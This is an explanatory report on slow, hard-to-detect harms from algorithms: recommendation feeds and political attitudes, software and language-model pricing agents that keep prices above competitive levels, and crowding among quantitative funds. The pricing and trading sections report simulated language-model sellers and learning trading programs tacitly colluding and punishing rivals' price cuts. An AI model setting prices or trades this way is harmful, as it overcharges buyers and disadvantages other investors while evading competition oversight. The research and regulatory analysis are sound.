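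In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube with either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had limited effects on their opinions. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalizes typical viewers quickly, but weaker evidence about slow change. A short session can't show what happens over a year, and an automated account has no opinions to change. The studies of viewing habits also count a video reached through a subscription as the viewer's own choice. On X, the algorithm influenced whom people followed, and if YouTube's does the same, recommendations led to some of those subscriptions.

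### Weeks and years

None of the experiments above tracked people's attitudes for more than six months. Twitter kept a random group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, but its 2022 study measured which political content the algorithm amplified, not how users' beliefs changed. Experts commenting on the X study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) stressed the lack of long-term evidence. One of them, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán, noted that the effect might grow or fade over time.

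The X data contain a clue. If the algorithm kept pushing people's views at the same rate, those who had used it for a long time should be much more conservative than those who had used it for seven weeks. The averages that Gauthier and colleagues published look quite different:

| Measure | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm for seven weeks | Already used algorithm and stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
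| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
| Considered Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Held a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% |

After seven weeks, the people who switched had about the same opinions as those who had been using the algorithm all along. This suggests a single shift that levels off, but doesn't prove it, because the last column describes a different set of people and the study didn't report how long they had used the algorithm. If these established users would have been more liberal than the switchers without the algorithm, it might have moved them further than the table suggests. The last row also doesn't fit well with the idea that followed accounts build up over time, since the established users were less likely to follow a conservative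 account than those who had just switched.

The longest trend isn't evidence that feeds are the main cause either. According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, and Facebook has existed for only about half that time. Something else must have started the rise, though feeds may have added to it.

The feeds also change from year to year, which limits how long any result stays valid. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) concerns one such change. Even the effect on engagement may be unstable. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months. Results from seven weeks in 2023 may therefore be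 a poor guide to X in 2026. A long-run holdout like Twitter's would help, because it compares users over the same years.

### Harm or only change?

The best-established effect of ranking algorithms is that people spend more time on the platform. Whether this harms them depends on what they would have done instead. Iyer reports that people in Meta's chronological-feed group used TikTok and YouTube for some of the time they saved, so a user who spends an hour on one feed might otherwise have spent much of it on another.

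Some people will welcome the political shift on X and others won't. Becoming more conservative or more liberal isn't a harm in itself. It would be easier to call the shift a harm if people had ended up with false beliefs or had objected on learning what caused it, but the experiment didn't test either. People's life satisfaction didn't change. It is still reasonable to worry about power, because one company's ranking can move millions of people in the same direction without their knowing. That concern would apply whichever way the company moved them.

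Growing hostility toward the other party, known as affective polarization, is easier to count as a harm, since few people would choose to like their neighbors less, but its consequences are less certain. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars see little connection between affective polarization and support for political violence or undemocratic behavior. Their own experiment reduced affective polarization without detectably changing support for violence.

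Users' own judgments are the most direct evidence of harm, and they are mixed. People in Milli's study didn't want the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them, but they slightly preferred its choices overall. They were already using Twitter, so the feed may have shaped the preferences they reported.

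## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Higher prices for the same product are a less disputed harm than changes in people's politics. Many sellers now let software set or recommend their prices. If the software keeps prices slightly above the level that competition would produce, which economists call supracompetitive, each customer loses a few cents at a time, and quite possibly nobody has broken the law.

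### Four routes to a high price

Competitors who agree to keep prices up are explicitly colluding, and software can help them do it. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes a 2016 case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects its rivals to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Two gas stations on the same corner can do this just by watching each other's signs.

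Rivals may also buy pricing advice from the same software company. If the company combines their confidential sales data or gives them all similar advice, their prices can rise together even if they never speak to each other.

Finally, each seller may use its own program, instructed only to maximize profit, and the programs may arrive at high prices by trial and error. They might have learned to punish price cuts, which would be a form of tacit collusion, or they might just have failed to find that a lower price would earn more. Buyers pay the same either way. A failure to learn may correct itself, but sellers have no reason to stop punishing price cuts if doing so keeps their profits high.

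### How simulated sellers learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration of independent learning. It simulated two sellers of similar products, each using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, to choose one of 15 prices in every period. Each seller's program keeps a table that estimates how much profit, now and later, each price will bring in each situation. A situation is the pair of prices that the sellers charged last time, so the table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries.

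After each period, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the resulting situation. The last term is the highest estimate in the table for s′. The learning rate α determines how much the latest experience counts, and δ determines how much the future counts.

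At first the programs choose prices at random, then they gradually shift to choosing the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, about two-thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and under 2 percent after a million.

Under competition, both sellers in this market charge about 1.47 and each earns 22.3 units of profit. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 units from each product. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 units in that period, a gain of 7.2. But if the cut leads to even one period at competitive prices, the seller loses 11.5 units, more than it gained.

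A program can learn to avoid price cuts because the update formula includes the estimated value of the next situation in the entry for cutting. If the rival usually responds with a low price, that value falls, and eventually the entry for cutting drops below the entry for leaving the price alone. The rival has separate entries for the situation after a cut, so it can learn to respond by charging less than it normally does. Random experiments keep producing price cuts during training, and two programs that answered each cut with endless low prices would get stuck at those prices. The programs in the study learned to return to high prices after a cut.

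Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller, πN is the profit under competition and πM is the profit under monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The average was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High profits alone don't prove that the programs were punishing price cuts, so the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically cost the seller 3 to 4 percent of its long-run profits. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, or set them to give little weight to future profits, the profit gain mostly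 disappeared. Together, these results are strong evidence of tacit collusion inside the simulation.

The main objection is that the training takes too long. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to stabilize, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise much earlier, and that companies could train their programs in a simulation first. When they tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance would therefore shorten the wait, but learning in a real market could still take months.

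Other learning methods often produce competitive prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard methods in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Prices ended close to cost in 20 of 21 pairings, excluding one method that kept prices near the maximum when paired with itself. So Q-learning isn't representative of pricing software. But slow learning can also hurt buyers. Pairs that learned without analyzing their rivals' prices typically took about 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices, or almost six years if each period lasts five minutes.

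### Language models and price wars

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first released in 2024 and last updated in August 2026, two sellers in almost the same simulated market each used GPT-4 to set prices. In each of a run's 300 periods, the model received its costs, its own sales and profits, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The models could not communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was a program.

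The experiment compared two sets of instructions that both made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the model should not take actions that "undermine profitability." The other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each, both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the one about profitability led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Models given the profitability instructions answered yes all 20 times when asked whether undercutting sells more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. A shop owner could easily choose between these wordings without realizing that the choice affects competition.

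The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the profitability instructions. The average price was 1.79, which is 71 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit gain was 0.43, about half what Calvano's programs achieved.

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' notes. Of 88,419 sentences of plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether these sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early periods in each run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. The model chose substantially higher prices. Erasing the other notes might have caused part of that change, but prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting instead,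 so the content of the notes clearly mattered.

The models responded only weakly to each other's price cuts. Under the profitability instructions, a 10-cent cut by one seller was followed, on average, by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one moves permanently to 1.66. If the other keeps responding at that rate, its price settles at about 1.87, and the first seller earns about 39 units per period instead of 33.8. Punishment that mild would not deter a seller that tried a cut. In a separate experiment that paired the two sets of instructions, the seller with the undercutting instructions charged less and earned more. High prices may therefore have persisted mainly because the models avoided testing price cuts. But this calculation uses an average response, and the models may have punished large cuts more harshly.

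Fish and colleagues told some models that profit now is better than profit later, which should have encouraged price cuts by making future punishment less of a deterrent. The instruction barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with it and 1.689 without it, and the models given it mentioned price wars more often.

Other experiments suggest that whether language models keep prices high depends on how sellers set them up. Bichler and colleagues found that the models sustained high prices, even for identical products, when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved toward cost when the models saw only summaries of their own profits and, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices with a probability for each. When the two models had different setups, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge just below it, which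 kept both prices above cost.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that telling models to avoid collusion can lower prices, even without explaining how to avoid it. They also found that using models of different sizes didn't reliably lower prices, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow it. Language models can also write the pricing rules that ordinary software then applies. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), most models chose a high starting price and then copied the competitor's moves. The more advanced models reached higher prices than most groups of human participants.

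### When competitors use the same model

Two sellers who ask the same language model for pricing advice will tend to get similar answers. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. In the analysis, one number describes the model's tendency to recommend high prices, and a second, output fidelity, describes how closely its answers follow that tendency. The developer periodically retrains the model on how well its past advice worked.

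An example with invented payoffs shows why similar answers matter. Each seller earns 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 12 and the other earns 2. When the prices match half the time, a high price earns 6 on average and a low price earns 9, so retraining pushes the model toward low prices. Once they match more than about 71 percent of the time, a high price earns more on average, and retraining pushes the model toward high prices. If they always match, a high price earns 10 and a low price earns 6.

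Cao and Hu find a similar threshold in output fidelity. Below it, prices always become competitive in the long run, while above it, either competitive or collusive prices can last, depending on where the model starts. Companies generally want consistent answers from a model, so ordinary efforts to make it more reliable could push it over the threshold. This is a theoretical result about two sellers, and it requires the developer to retrain the model on its customers' profits. Nobody has shown that the developers of general-purpose models do this for pricing advice.

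### German gas stations

In real markets, researchers rarely know which firms use which pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German gas stations, where advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had every station's prices from 2016 to 2018 but no list of which had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

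A well-managed station might both buy software and earn higher margins for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They then estimated the effect on the margin between the retail and wholesale price:

| Market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 cents per liter (about 9%) |
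| Adopters with no competitor in their ZIP code | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents per liter (about 38%) |

Better demand prediction alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would also benefit a station without competitors. In markets where both stations adopted the software, margins didn't start to rise until about a year later, which fits slow learning. Stations there also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately.

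Assad and colleagues inferred from pricing behavior which stations had adopted the software, so they may have misclassified stations that changed their pricing for another reason. Also, if a brand's headquarters introduced a new pricing policy along with the software, comparing brands would not separate the effects of the policy and the software. But a new policy would be unlikely to raise margins only where the competing station nearby had changed its pricing too.

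### Rents and the efficiency explanation

For rents, the efficiency explanation is more plausible. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared US apartment buildings with and without pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts, which suggests it helped managers respond to demand. If managers had been charging too little during a boom, better software would raise rents even without weakening competition.

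But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software. The researchers' statistical tests favored a model in which users of the same software set rents jointly over one in which each building maximized its own profit. They estimated an extra markup of about $25 per apartment per month. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers, building on their approach, estimated $70 per month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the methods are related and the estimates still differ almost threefold. The efficiency and coordination explanations could also both be right if the software helps renters in a bust and hurts them in a boom.

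### A price rise too small to notice

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, investigated Aprix, a company that recommends daily prices to gas stations. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a 2024 analysis in which CADE's economists compared the prices of Aprix's clients with those of other stations in the same towns from 2015 to 2022. Use of the software was associated with a price increase of about R$0.02 to R$0.03 per liter of gasoline, or 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

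A driver who buys 40 liters a week would pay about R$1 more per week, or roughly 20 US cents. Gas prices often change by more than that for ordinary reasons, so the driver would probably never notice. If a city had 500,000 such drivers and every station raised its price by this amount, together they would pay an extra R$26 million a year, or about $5 million.

If a station's weekly price typically varies by R$0.10, detecting an increase of R$0.025 takes about 256 observations from stations with the software and 256 from stations without it, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. A driver who recorded one price a week at one station of each kind would need almost five years. A regulator with data on hundreds of stations could collect that many observations in a week, though it would need more to allow for differences that existed before the software arrived.

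CADE's economists called the effect "low" and warned that it did not prove the software had raised prices. They didn't know when each station had started using the software, so they used early 2020, when Aprix was expanding rapidly, as the start date for all of them. The pandemic began at about the same time and may have affected clients and other stations differently. The software might also have helped stations set better prices independently.

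The estimate could also be too low. Some clients probably adopted the software after 2020, which would reduce the measured effect. If other stations in town responded to Aprix's clients by raising their own prices, the comparison would miss that part of the increase. Aprix's marketing gives some reason for suspicion, since the company told station owners in one webinar, "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!"

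### Screens, event studies and audits

Competition authorities have long looked for unusually stable prices. A cartel often holds its price steady while costs fluctuate, so a variance screen flags markets where the standard deviation of prices is low relative to the average. In 2006, Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues supported this idea with the case of a cartel that sold frozen fish to the US military. After the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation more than tripled.

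Pricing algorithms may not produce the stable prices that the screen detects. In more than a third of Calvano's simulations, prices moved in a repeating cycle even though profits stayed far above the competitive level. The screen could also flag a market without collusion if its costs are stable. It is easy to run on public prices and useful for deciding where to look, but it can miss markets with prices above the competitive level.

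An adoption event study, like the ones in Germany and Brazil, compares prices before and after sellers start using pricing software. It can detect a small effect across many sellers, but only if it lasts long enough. A six-month study of German stations would have found almost nothing, because margins took a year to rise. The study also needs unaffected sellers for comparison, and few remain once most of the market uses the software.

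In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed auditing a seller's own data instead. Their audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the market that Calvano and Fish simulated, a seller that charges 1.92 against a rival's 1.92 has a regret of 7.2 units per period, because it would have earned that much more by charging 1.66. When both charge the competitive price of 1.47, regret is zero. A seller that repeatedly forgoes extra profit fails the audit because it may be colluding.

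The strict version of the test checks, for each price the seller charged, whether some other price would have done better on those occasions. A weaker version checks only whether the seller could have done better by charging one fixed price throughout. Bichler and colleagues note that, with identical products, sellers that pass the strict test earn almost no profit above cost, whereas sellers can pass the weaker test with prices above the competitive level.

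Even the strict test has flaws. The auditor must know the seller's costs, at least roughly. In the simulated market, 1.92 would be the best response to 1.92 for a seller whose unit cost was 1.53 instead of 1, so a seller that exaggerated its costs could pass. The auditor must also estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged, which requires some experimentation. If one seller holds its price at 1.92, a rival that charges 1.66 has no regret, so the audit would catch only the first seller even though both prices are well above the competitive level. The audit would also fail a seller that was merely bad at setting prices.

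Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a pricing program and test it, for example by forcing a price cut and watching the response. Human managers couldn't be tested this way. For language models, investigators would need to reproduce the whole setup, because Bichler's results suggest that the format of the price history can matter as much as the instructions.

### What competition law covers

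In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who merely watch each other and charge similar prices do not violate it. The legal disputes are therefore about whether using the same software amounts to an agreement.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, customers of Las Vegas hotels argued that competing hotels had restrained competition by licensing the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the hotels' independent purchases of the software did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. The customers did not claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

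The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, concerned that kind of sharing. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents. It may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that limited rent cuts. RealPage paid no fine to the government and admitted no wrongdoing.

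California went further with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data. The law prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy and pressuring anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive a motion to dismiss. But neither prohibition seems to cover two shops that separately ask the same language model for pricing advice, with no conspiracy or pressure.

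Brazil's competition law prohibits influencing competitors to behave uniformly, and CADE, the competition authority, can enforce it without proving an agreement between them. Aprix settled the case in April 2026 without a finding that it had broken the law. It agreed to pay about R$71,000, keep its clients' data separate, and leave clients free to reject its recommendations. It must also tell CADE whenever its clients reach 20 percent of a local market. This requirement suits a slow-onset harm because it triggers a review before anyone has to show that prices rose.

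Most of these remedies restrict using confidential data or pressuring sellers to follow a recommendation. They would do little about the sellers in Fish's experiments, which had access only to their own results and their competitor's public prices. A US Justice Department official warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," but a company that fully understands its model may still charge high prices without agreeing to anything.

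A UK market investigation fits this case better than a cartel case does because, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), it may let the CMA remedy coordination without establishing whether the companies reached any understanding. The CMA would still have to decide what to order. A court can tell cartel members to stop talking to each other, but telling a seller to ignore its competitors' public prices could make the market less competitive.

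## Financial models that crowd into the same positions

Investment funds with similar models can end up holding the same stocks, just as sellers with similar software can end up charging similar prices. Quantitative funds use statistical models to choose investments, often across thousands of stocks. Crowding occurs when many investors hold similar positions that are large relative to how much the market can absorb if they sell. It can build up for years without causing losses, until several funds try to sell at once.

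### Safe for one fund, unsafe for forty

Suppose investors trade 2 million shares of a company a day, and a fund can sell up to 10 percent of that without moving the price much. A fund with 500,000 shares could sell them all in two and a half days, which its risk managers would reasonably consider safe.

If 40 funds each hold 500,000 shares, together they own 20 million, which equals ten days of total trading volume. Selling them at the same careful pace would take 100 trading days, about five months. No fund wants to be last, so they would all sell faster and the price would drop.

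Now suppose a different fund bought its shares each month. The time needed for all of them to sell would have grown by two and a half days a month for more than three years, while the time each fund needed to sell alone stayed at two and a half days. Even a perfectly sensitive alarm on a single fund's positions would have missed this, because the danger came from what the other funds held.

Borrowing makes crowded positions more dangerous. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) describe a fund with leverage of 8:1, which uses $25 million of its investors' money to support $100 million of stocks it owns and $100 million of short positions. (To short a stock, a fund borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.) If these positions lose $2 million, the fund has lost 8 percent of its capital. To get back to 8:1, it has to shrink each side by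 about $8 million, selling stocks it owns and buying back stocks it shorted. Both kinds of trade move prices against every other fund with the same positions, and those funds may then have to shrink their positions too.

### Why independent funds converge

Funds can end up with the same positions without copying each other. Khandani and Lo point out that quantitative managers study the same historical data, so they find the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap stocks to outperform expensive ones. Many also use the same few commercial risk models to build their portfolios.

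Better forecasting can increase the overlap, according to *Misplaced Anxiety?*, a paper by the quantitative asset manager Acadian. Suppose each fund's forecast for a stock is the correct value plus an independent random error. If the errors have the same variance as the correct values, any two funds' forecasts have a correlation of 0.5. If better models cut the variance of the errors by three-quarters, the correlation rises to 0.8.

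Some strategies also make crowding hard for investors to see. A momentum fund buys stocks that have recently gone up, so other funds' purchases make a stock look more attractive. Lou and Polk (2022) argue in *Comomentum* that this makes it nearly impossible for a momentum investor to tell how much money is already in the trade. A value fund, by contrast, buys stocks that look cheap, so if too many others do the same, the price rises and the fund stops buying.

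### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses within days. Press reports the following week put their losses for the month so far at 5 to 30 percent. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on each of the first two days of heavy losses.

Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the kind many of them used. Every day it buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. It usually makes money because part of each day's price movement reverses. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they do when a large fund spends several days selling. Its losses are therefore a rough indicator of forced sales.

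| Date | Daily return | Daily return with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, measured against the strategy's normal variation in 2006. With leverage, it was about a quarter of the fund's capital. A fund that kept all its positions would have recovered most of this on Friday and finished the week down about 5 percent, allowing for compounding. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday night would have finished down about 15 percent. Each fund was prudent to cut risk, but doing so increased the losses for all of them.

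Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund sold its stock portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sale moved prices against similar funds, which then cut their own positions. The rebound supports this explanation, because prices should recover from a forced sale but not from bad news about the companies. The losses were also worst in some groups of medium-sized stocks, which such funds had the most reason to trade because small stocks are hard to trade in bulk and large ones offered this strategy little profit.

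The vulnerability had taken years to develop. In August 1998, when a crisis in bond markets crippled the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. As more money went into such strategies, their returns shrank. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.13 percent in 2007. A fund that used 2:1 leverage in 1998 would have needed almost 9:1 by 2007 to earn the same return. This is a calculation, not a record of what funds borrowed, but it shows how a fund could have reported steady returns while becoming much more fragile.

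There were also faint signs in the weeks before the crash. In a follow-up paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) simulated portfolios based on five well-known patterns in stock prices. The three that bought cheap stocks began to decline at the start of July, which they call unremarkable in itself. Starting in late July, the five patterns explained an unusual amount of the difference in trading volume between stocks, as they would if funds were selling portfolios built on them. Khandani and Lo date one short burst of selling to August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one to August 6. They suggest that high-frequency funds that normally stood ready to buy and sell pulled back on August 8, so the remaining sales moved prices further.

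Khandani and Lo stress that all their evidence is indirect, because they had no access to any fund's records. They say the crash could also have started without any fund being in trouble, if several managers sensibly decided to reduce their borrowing at about the same time without knowing how crowded their strategy was.

### The slow losses of 2025 and the faster ones of 2026

A crowded strategy can also lose money gradually. From June to late July 2025, quantitative stock funds lost about 4.2 percent, according to an estimate by Goldman Sachs, whose prime brokerage lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. Meanwhile the American stock market rose by about 8 percent and was fairly calm.

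The loss averaged about 0.11 percent a day over 38 trading days. If a fund's daily returns normally had a standard deviation of 0.44 percent, this would be a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which the CUSUM chart described earlier takes about 139 days to detect. The total loss would be only about 1.5 standard deviations of the fund's 38-day returns. Journalists were writing about the losses by July, but hardly anyone could explain them.

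MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) offers an explanation based on its models of stock returns. Volatile stocks and heavily shorted stocks did well that summer, while profitable companies did badly, the opposite of what many quantitative funds bet on. Stocks that were both volatile and heavily shorted rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects would predict. Nearly half of the most heavily shorted stocks were also highly volatile, so a fund that shorted many of them would probably have lost more than its risk model predicted.

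MSCI also concludes that funds were partly unwinding crowded positions, but the evidence for this is weaker. It relies on a fall in the correlation between stocks that tend to attract the same investors. MSCI measures that correlation over 63 trading days, much longer than the episode, and stocks that funds are selling together should, if anything, become more correlated during the sale. MSCI had no data on what the funds held, and it sells the crowding score it used.

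More losses followed in October 2025 and January 2026. Hedgeweek (2026) reports that Goldman estimated a loss of about 1 percent over the first half of January, while UBS estimated 2.8 percent for US-focused funds. Goldman's analysts blamed crowded trades, bets against volatile stocks, and bad luck with individual companies.

Losses came faster in summer 2026. Bloomberg's Justina Lee reported in July that quantitative stock funds had lost 3.1 percent in five days, their worst such stretch since December 2023, and another 2.1 percent the following week. Momentum funds had done well for almost three years by holding the winners of the AI boom, but then chip stocks fell sharply. The S&P 500 rose steadily during the second week, so the index again showed little sign of trouble.

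The losses were painful but not disastrous. Hedgeweek's *AI-led market reversal hits quant hedge funds as crowded trades unravel* reports that the funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4 percent in late June to 10.8 percent, though its figures may cover slightly different dates. Stock-picking funds that relied on human judgment lost 2.2 percent over the same period because many of them owned the same technology companies. Investors who have never used a trading model can therefore also be part of a crowded trade.

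### How to measure a crowd

The most direct measure of crowding is the overlap between funds' holdings. If one fund has half its money in a stock and another has 30 percent, they overlap by 30 percent on that stock. The overlaps for all stocks add up to a total between 0 and 100 percent. But Lou and Polk note that researchers can't observe much of what hedge funds do, including their borrowing and short positions. Overlap also matters little if the funds are small compared with the market.

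Days to liquidate, the measure in the example of the 40 funds, takes the size of the market into account:

days to liquidate = shares held / (daily volume × share of volume the sellers can take)

In a crisis, trading volume can be a misleading guide to how long a sale will take, because panic selling raises volume. Average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange reached 3.6 billion shares in the week of the 2007 crash, compared with 1.9 billion in a more normal week later that month. At the higher volume, a sale that normally takes 100 days would appear to take only 53, even though the market had become worse at absorbing sales.

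Lou and Polk avoid the need for holdings data by looking for the effect of a crowd on prices. If many funds buy and sell the same group of stocks together, those stocks should move together more than their businesses can explain. Each month, Lou and Polk rank stocks by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and take the top and bottom tenths. They use a year of weekly returns and remove the movements that come from a stock's industry, the whole market, company size, and whether the stock is cheap or expensive. They then calculate how closely each stock's remaining movements match those of its group. The average for the winners and losers is what they call comomentum:

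comomentum = ½ × (average correlation among winners + average correlation among losers)

Between 1965 and 2011, comomentum averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. When it was in its highest fifth, a momentum strategy returned 12.7 percentage points less over the next year than when it was in its lowest fifth, and about 13 points less in the year after that. The strategy was also more prone to large, sudden losses. Comomentum did not predict lower returns or large losses between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned few stocks. This makes it more likely that the measure detects crowding by professional investors and not a permanent feature of stock prices.

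The measure identifies dangerous years much better than dangerous weeks, because it uses a full year of returns and is slow to detect a crowd that forms quickly. It also covers only momentum, so an investor who wants to detect a different crowd has to guess which stocks that crowd is trading.

### The case that the fear is overstated

Acadian argues that worries about another crash like the one in 2007 are mostly misplaced. Before that crash, simple quantitative strategies had done extremely well, money was pouring in, and calm markets encouraged borrowing. In the 2020s, Acadian finds, the same strategies struggled to beat the market and did not attract steady inflows. Investors now often have to wait longer to withdraw money from hedge funds, banks have less leverage, and many funds borrow from several brokers, so trouble at one broker is less likely to spread.

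Acadian also distinguishes crowding from shared bad luck. If amateur investors bid up unprofitable companies, every fund that shorts them will lose money, even if the funds' positions are small enough to close easily. Shared bad luck may explain much of the losses in the summer of 2025 better than crowding does, and the data MSCI used can't rule it out.

The evidence on current crowding is less convincing. Acadian argues that quantitative managers aren't converging, based on the spread of returns among funds that don't short stocks, but the funds at the center of the 2007 crash did short them. Some of its other indicators are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them. Acadian is also a quantitative manager itself, so it has an interest in reassuring clients. It does acknowledge that hedge fund leverage reached a record in 2025 and that strict risk limits at some large funds could force quick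 sales.

Acadian published its paper before the losses of July 2026, and those losses partly support both sides. The funds lost money in crowded positions, including the technology stocks that Acadian had described as mainly other investors' speculation. But the losses did not set off a collapse like the one in 2007, and the funds remained well ahead for the year.

### Programs that learn to trade less

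Trading programs can also harm other investors by trading too cautiously. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several programs receive accurate information about what an asset will soon be worth and choose how much of it to buy or sell. Large orders push the price toward the asset's true value, which reduces every program's profit. The programs therefore earn most as a group if they all place small orders, although each could earn more by placing a large order while the others keep theirs small.

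The programs learned by trial and error, using the same method as the simulated sellers that learned to punish price cuts. They could not communicate, yet their average profits were above the competitive level across the market conditions tested. They reached these profits in two ways.

When there was little random trading and many investors responded only to price, the programs learned a punishment strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near its expected level. If it moved too far, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits and discouraged each program from abandoning cautious trading.

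Under other conditions, the programs learned badly. Suppose a large order earns 12 or loses 8 with equal probability, for an average of 2, while a small order always earns 1. A program that values each order size by its latest result will stop placing large orders after the first loss, so it never learns that they pay better on average. After a win, it overvalues large orders only until the next loss, because it keeps placing them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity," and it is profitable when every program has the same flaw.

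Both mechanisms differ from crowding, in which funds build up positions that are too large and may lose heavily when they sell. These programs trade too little on the information they have, and they keep making money. The cost falls steadily on the investors who trade with them, and prices become a less accurate guide to what assets are worth. In a real market this would be a slow-onset harm, with no crash to reveal it.

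It is unclear whether real trading programs behave this way. The simulated programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to stabilize. At one round per millisecond of trading time, that would take between about a day and eight and a half years, and real programs often get feedback on a trade much more slowly than that. All the programs in the main experiments also used the same method with the same settings. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how sophisticated to be, they often settled on less advanced methods, so the possibility of using better software might not break up the arrangement.

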